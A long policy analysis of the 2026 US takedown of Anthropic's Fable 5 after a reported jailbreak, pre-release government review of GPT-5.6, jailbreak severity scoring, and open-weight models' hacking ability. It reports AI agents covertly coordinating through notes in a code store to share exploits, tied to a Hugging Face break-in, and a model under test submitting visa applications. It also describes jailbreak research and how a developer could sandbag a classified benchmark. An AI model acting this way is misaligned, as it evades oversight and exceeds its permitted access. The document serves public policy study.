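Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share its report, according to an Axios story quoted in Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also phoned the White House about it, Fortune (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials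 involved, and President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including American and foreign hospitals and banks.

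It is hard to see why the order included Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but Mythos 5 had no such safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) implies that those partners could still use Mythos Preview. If so, they kept most of the same hacking ability.

### Could weaker models do the same?

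The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams often use such demonstrations, called proofs of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real and that a fix works.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models named in the report could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

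On that evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who has held two government advisory roles and said Anthropic was not paying her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

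Anthropic's test is still weaker evidence than it appears. Models find a flaw much more easily when someone points them to the faulty code, as AISLE's experiments with small models showed, and Anthropic doesn't say in its account how it prompted the other models. The test also covers only the flaws Amazon's researchers happened to find. A method that gets past the safeguards for easy flaws might also work for difficult ones that only Fable 5 can find. To rule that out, testers would have to try the method on harder targets. Anthropic has not described such a test, though it says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models.

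### What the government feared

The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Most of what is known comes from officials' comments to reporters. The administration feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and use the model for attacks. According to CNAS, it described the source of the warning as a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that the administration did not view other models as national security threats.

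That comment seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report. The official may have meant that only Fable 5 had Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards, which would be a reasonable distinction. On that view, any gap in the safeguards is alarming because people might next use it to reach those abilities.

Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to act before the order. CNAS says the government issued it after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Politico reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

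Some observers suspected another motive for the order, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports this suspicion and argues that the Commerce Department could end it by explaining the threat. Without a published reason, other companies also couldn't tell what would get their own models withdrawn.

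### The legal grounds

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. They can apply even inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular transactions. It often sends such letters to chip companies about certain customers in China. According to Just Security, the breadth of this letter is unprecedented.

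Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Rule 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

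Both grounds require something that the export rules cover. Until then, the department had applied its AI controls to weights or source code, never to a model itself. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name one.

Another question is whether anything left the country. Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and a customer abroad receives only its answers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The argument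 has some force, but legislators sometimes write a bill only to remove doubt about an existing power.

The second ground seems particularly weak, because the rule concerns specific countries and the letter applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown does accept that there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's powers. Because the department has lifted the order, the court may never decide whether it was lawful. The government could then use the same powers again with the legal question still open.

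### The return, and who tested the safeguards

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so for a few days only the version without cyber safeguards was available.

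The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after weeks of negotiation, according to CyberScoop. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. It had been on sale for three days before going offline for about 18. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No law required such approval, and one person familiar with the dispute had told Axios in June that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

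Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how many other methods might work. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than the old one. In a blog post quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris had argued that nobody could remove the ability in the report without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

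CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old safeguards, their assessment supports Anthropic's view that the order was an overreaction. But the public knows of this assessment only through Anthropic, which did not give the number of attempts or the success rate. The safeguards could also be strong overall and still have the gap that worried the White House.

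Britain's AISI posed the most serious challenge to the model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. According to CNAS, which cites the system card, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step agent tasks within days. Yet Anthropic maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

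These accounts are compatible because Anthropic doesn't count a jailbreak as universal if each new situation takes extra effort, but a patient attacker might not mind that effort. AISI's result deserved more attention than Amazon's because it concerned how far a skilled team could get with sustained work. Even so, Fable 5 seems to have held up better than GPT-5.5, which AISI needed six hours to jailbreak.

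Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the safeguards in a bug bounty, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If testers needed 333 hours on average to find one, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be only 5% (*e*<sup>−3</sup>). The result therefore suggests that similarly skilled testers would need more than 333 hours on average. But ten people working full-time put in more than 333 hours in a week, and AISI's experts made progress much faster than the bounty participants.

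### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

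- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the method.

The sum of the scores sets the starting level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

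Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a secret way into a huge number of systems. If the same jailbreak produced the same answer today, the gain would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

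The Log4Shell example also shows a weakness in adding up the scores. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability is one of the worst ever found. Anthropic therefore treats the total as a minimum, and assessors can raise the level when, for instance, the output is a new critical flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the easier cases. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a simple database attack example from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

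By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 because eight other models could produce the same exploit demonstration. The scale would therefore have settled the dispute only if both sides had accepted that comparison. The scale does not specify who should run the comparison, or how many models must have a capability before it counts as widely available. Like other tests of marginal risk, it has a moving baseline, so the same jailbreak will score lower each year.

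The discoverability score has a similar problem. A method scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. A powerful jailbreak found by AISI would therefore get a lower score, even though a foreign intelligence service might have equally good researchers.

CNAS proposes different criteria, including whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks by an agent. This would capture the difference between AISI's early result and its later one. Resilient Cyber points out that the scale also omits what the jailbroken model can reach. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with control of a company's servers pose very different risks, even if the same prompt jailbreaks both. Resilient Cyber also questions whether the companies whose models are at stake should own the scale, and favors an independent standards group instead.

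### Acting after release

The order showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a closed model. Amazon called officials on Thursday night, and by Friday evening Anthropic was removing a product that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That speed would be very valuable in a real emergency, such as a public jailbreak that let anyone write browser exploits. Even some critics of the order want the government to have the power to demand a shutdown. The blogger Zvi argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, but that the White House must be able to make such a demand when it has a good reason. He also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

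Finding out whether there was an emergency took longer. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had reported that other public models could find the same flaws. An independent laboratory would have needed more time to check this, but probably days rather than weeks. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak and tries it on other companies' models. A temporary shutdown that expired unless the testers confirmed the danger would have kept most of the protection with much less disruption.

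Testing before release did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, AISI and private firms to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. Everyone involved should still have expected some narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic had publicly warned of them. But nobody had agreed in advance which findings would justify a recall. If any narrow jailbreak is enough, no developer can keep a frontier model on sale, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them.

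The episode may also discourage people from reporting problems. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually tell its maker privately and expect a patch. A researcher who finds a jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it might lead to millions of customers losing a product, or that the government might treat routine defensive work as a threat. Anthropic has opened a bounty programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks and promised to tell the government promptly about significant ones. It also offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

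Although Anthropic was working more closely with the US government, it released the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in September without letting the UK's AISI test them first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. AISI's testers had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but they had no part in checking its successor before launch, when Anthropic could most easily have fixed any problems they found.

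## GPT-5.6 and the United States review of models before release

When the US government ordered Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it already had agreements to test new models before release, but it had not yet settled how to decide whether to delay a release, or for how long. Officials were still writing those rules when OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready, so they and the company had to improvise.

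### Testing by agreement

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified settings are especially useful for testing hacking ability, because the tests could include copies of military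 networks, or flaws that the NSA knows about and the software's maker doesn't, which public tests could not.

The agreements marked a change of direction. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. It kept testing models, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Its May announcement came a day after reports that officials were considering some kind of clearance for new models. The announcement describes sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements, but does not mention any power to delay a launch.

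### The order of 2 June

On 21 May, the White House called off a ceremony at which President Trump was to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, about three hours before it was due to start. The heads of five AI companies had been invited. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks told him some in the industry feared that a "voluntary" review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies, also part of Trump's coalition, had urged him to make testing mandatory.

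Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the order's text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May.

The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the two versions. The later version cut the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted.

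Most of the order concerns the government's own networks, the clearinghouse for software flaws and the prosecution of criminals who use AI. Section 3 deals with new models. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process in this table, which follows the text published by the White House:

| Clause | What it provides | What it doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | A classified benchmark of hacking ability; the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | How a developer could challenge the decision |
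| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered | How quickly the government must answer |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | How long the partners have the model before the public does |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together | What happens if they disagree |
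| 3(c) | Nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or clearance | Whether the government may use other laws to the same effect |

Under the clause, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. A developer that gives the government 30 days and then its partners another 30 would release the model to the public after 60 days.

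Cutting the government's review period from 90 days to 30 reduces both the number of models CAISI must test at once and the share of its lead that a developer loses. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the staff for long reviews, and cite a recent period when companies released six models in three months. At that rate, 90-day reviews would mean about six models under test at any time, while 30-day reviews would mean two. If open-weight rivals are four to seven months behind, a 30-day delay uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the developer's lead, and a 90-day delay could use up three quarters. The developer loses less if rivals learn partly by copying a released model's answers, because the delay then holds them back too.

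### GPT-5.6 under review

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported the request on 25 June and called it the first such request before a model's release. Fable 5 was still offline at the time.

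The next day OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model's three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a wide launch, and OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, ending a restricted period of 13 days (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*).

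The government made the request mainly because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, according to the source who described the request to Axios. Officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

OpenAI disagreed about the danger. It believed Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and rated the model below "Critical". AISI's later results partly support this, since Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network. But that network was built to be harder than most real ones, so Sol's failure doesn't show that weaker networks were safe from it.

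OpenAI also wrote that it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. It accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

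Those 13 days did little to help defenders patch their systems. In the earlier example, where attackers need a week to write an exploit and a machine's owner installs the fix on day 125, a 13-day head start reduces the exposure from 118 days to 105. Only 20 companies were involved, so most defenders got no head start.

The delay was more useful for testing safeguards. AISI's experts had jailbroken earlier models within hours or days, so a capable team can learn a lot in two weeks. The government had first seen the model a month earlier, however, and if CAISI could have run the same tests then, the public launch might not have needed to wait. There was also no agreed standard for GPT-5.6 to meet, because the benchmark and threshold weren't due until August.

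### Did the government approve it?

The participants gave conflicting accounts of the government's role. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. After the limits ended, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

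The official may be right about the law, but a company that gives officials a list of customers and waits for an answer is in practice asking for permission. Much of the press also treated the outcome as approval. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, Stan (2026) called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process.

Passing CAISI's tests doesn't prove that a model is safe, but customers could treat it as proof. If they do, developers outside the process may lose business even when their models are less dangerous.

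### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. The next day it discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft beforehand. However, Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that they had not yet seen details. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

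What the public knows comes mainly from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks. Her source said that neither term had a clear definition.
- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and not an early version.
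- Officials from several agencies run the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access by the developer's own staff.

Asking for a nearly finished model makes sense because AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it tested first. But a developer planning to launch in a few weeks has little time to fix the problems testers find.

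A late review also misses what happens inside the company before it begins. Nolan reports that an unreleased model was involved in July's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving one another notes in an internal code store. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided work. A review in the 30 days before launch would have come too late to prevent that, and the limits on staff access would help only during the review.

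Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend, since they are the only models a developer can't recall. Chinese developers probably wouldn't submit their models to the NSA anyway, but an American company could.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark, as the order does. Companies usually want high scores on public benchmarks and may train on the questions, but they have a reason to want a low score on this one. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model would otherwise score 60%. A developer that knew the tasks could train the model to fail a fifth of those it can solve, lowering its score to 48% while leaving its hacking ability almost intact. Attackers could also learn from a published list of tasks which abilities the government fears most, and perhaps which systems it considers weak.

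Secrecy has a drawback even here, because outsiders can't find the benchmark's mistakes. AISI disclosed the faulty router in Zero Energy, so readers could take it into account. If the NSA's test has a similar fault, only people with clearance can discover it, and the faulty test may delay a developer that can't examine it.

None of this explains why the framework itself is secret. Officials could publish who runs the review, how long it can take, how they choose trusted partners and how a company can appeal without helping anyone cheat on the tests. The order doesn't classify the framework, and the only defense an official gave Axios for withholding it was that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) found no clear official reason. It quotes Chris McGuire of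 the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. They ranged from the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and R Street to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts. They argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and let them shape their own regulation.

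Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, but exemption from review also spares them the delay. Which matters more depends on who their customers are. A bank or federal agency might insist on a reviewed model, while a start-up choosing a cheap coding tool probably won't care. Publishing the criteria would help in both cases, because a small company could then tell whether its next model might be covered and plan for the delay.

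Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to create civilian oversight, objects to the choice of the NSA. She told Nolan that this work belongs where people can see and question it. The NSA has the expertise to judge an attack, but it also benefits from finding flaws that others don't know about. CAISI, which did the GPT-5.6 tests, is in a civilian department, but under the order that department is only consulted on the process.

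### From release to control

By the autumn, officials were also worried about what models did during testing, without customer misuse. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It first told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

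The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, ending in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, one of which is risk to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

Six companies had already signed an accord with Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day. It had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

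| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when they will introduce technical controls on their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company could meet the January deadline with standards it wrote itself. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls would address incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but they would do much less about a customer who deliberately asks a model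 to attack someone, which was the concern behind the GPT-5.6 review.

There appears to be no public account of whether GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 went through the 30-day process. Google said in July that it had given the government an earlier model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it. But without a public list of covered models, outsiders can't tell whether reviews under the American framework have delayed a launch, led a developer to change a safeguard or turned up no problems.

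### Could a company refuse?

No developer is publicly known to have turned down a review. That alone doesn't prove coercion, because companies benefit from expert testing, including tests on classified systems that they couldn't arrange themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI signed up in 2024, well before the government withdrew any company's model, and OpenAI was working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the Fable 5 order.

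The law firm Skadden warns that companies that refuse to take part may still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that companies that engage early may help shape the network of partners.

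Clause 3(c) of the order protects developers less than it appears to. It says that Section 3 doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, but it doesn't stop the government from using other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't win a case by relying on 3(c) alone.

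OpenAI therefore had to answer the White House's request while its main rival's best public model was offline by government order. It could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen how quickly officials could act against a company that did not do what they wanted. It complied with terms it publicly criticised.

Testing by CAISI looks voluntary, because developers submitted their models when they had little to fear from refusing, but the limit of 20 approved companies does not. Launch limits would look more voluntary if a developer had declined one, released a covered model on its own schedule and suffered no retaliation. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but has not signed the accord. This may show that a company can stay out of one arrangement, but it is weak evidence about whether a company can refuse a direct request to hold back a model.

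Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, the government would get access through back channels on terms set case by case. GPT-5.6's review largely happened that way even though Trump had signed the order, because the rules under it weren't ready. Part of the problem remains because the finished rules are secret, so a developer that takes part has no public standard to hold officials to. If a developer with a dangerous model refuses to take part, the government's fallback is a power that no court has yet upheld for use against AI models.

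## Open-weight models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

The American review framework excludes open-weight models, but governments test them anyway. Although the tests can't lead to a recall, they show defenders what attackers can now do and how soon anyone may be able to run a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

The most capable open-weight models of 2026 come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot AI. Z.ai makes the GLM series, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi.

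### How to measure a lag

To measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones, testers give it and a series of older closed models the same tasks. They find the oldest closed model that scored as well and count the months between the two release dates. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and on AISI's short hacking exercises it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier.

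AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated the lag at four to seven months using this method. The institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The July comparison used 70 exercises, with five attempts at each. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open models did worse on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was already behind the frontier in hacking ability when it was released. V4-Pro's lag on this network was therefore longer than seven months, and the published estimate describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models.

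AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long task, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

The open models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

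Opus is also an expensive model to compare with. When CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ*, and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

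*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of all the models it has tested.

On the published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The higher-scoring model then has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 91% of the time.

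In its May report, CAISI scored V4-Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. CAISI judged V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4-Pro look only two months behind. But CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, which developers can't easily train on. In its technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

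### Why the British and American figures differ

The two governments' figures differ mostly because they measure different things. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes this clear, because it gives a separate result for hacking:

| Open model | Tester and tasks | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking exercises | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
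| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking exercises | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The two bodies compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of the same closed model. CAISI's eight-month figure for V4-Pro measures overall ability, and hacking counts for only a fifth of it. The rest covers software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The only hacking score for V4-Pro in CAISI's results table is also an estimate, based on a sample of the tasks.

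Some of the remaining difference comes from which model V4-Pro is matched to. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's results as placing V4-Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Matching it to Opus 4.5 gives a lag of five months, and matching it to GPT-5 gives eight.

CAISI's charts also compare American models with Chinese ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing closed models with open ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when CAISI tested it in late 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, scored 49.5%.

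### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI then tested the model together, and NIST published the results on 23 July.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 bugs | 0 | 0 | 20 |
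| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack on Chrome's V8 engine, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever taking control of the program. Its failure to do so on any of the 41 bugs is good evidence that it rarely could, though a true success rate of up to about 7% would also fit that result. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six or seven. NIST concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

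The agencies did not name the best US models. Those models averaged 76%, well above the 57% that CAISI had recently reported for Mythos Preview, so the group probably included newer models. The comparison therefore shows that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, but not by how many months.

The model's safeguards did nothing to stop it from writing exploits or attacking the network. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that did not state a harmful purpose. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals by retraining it.

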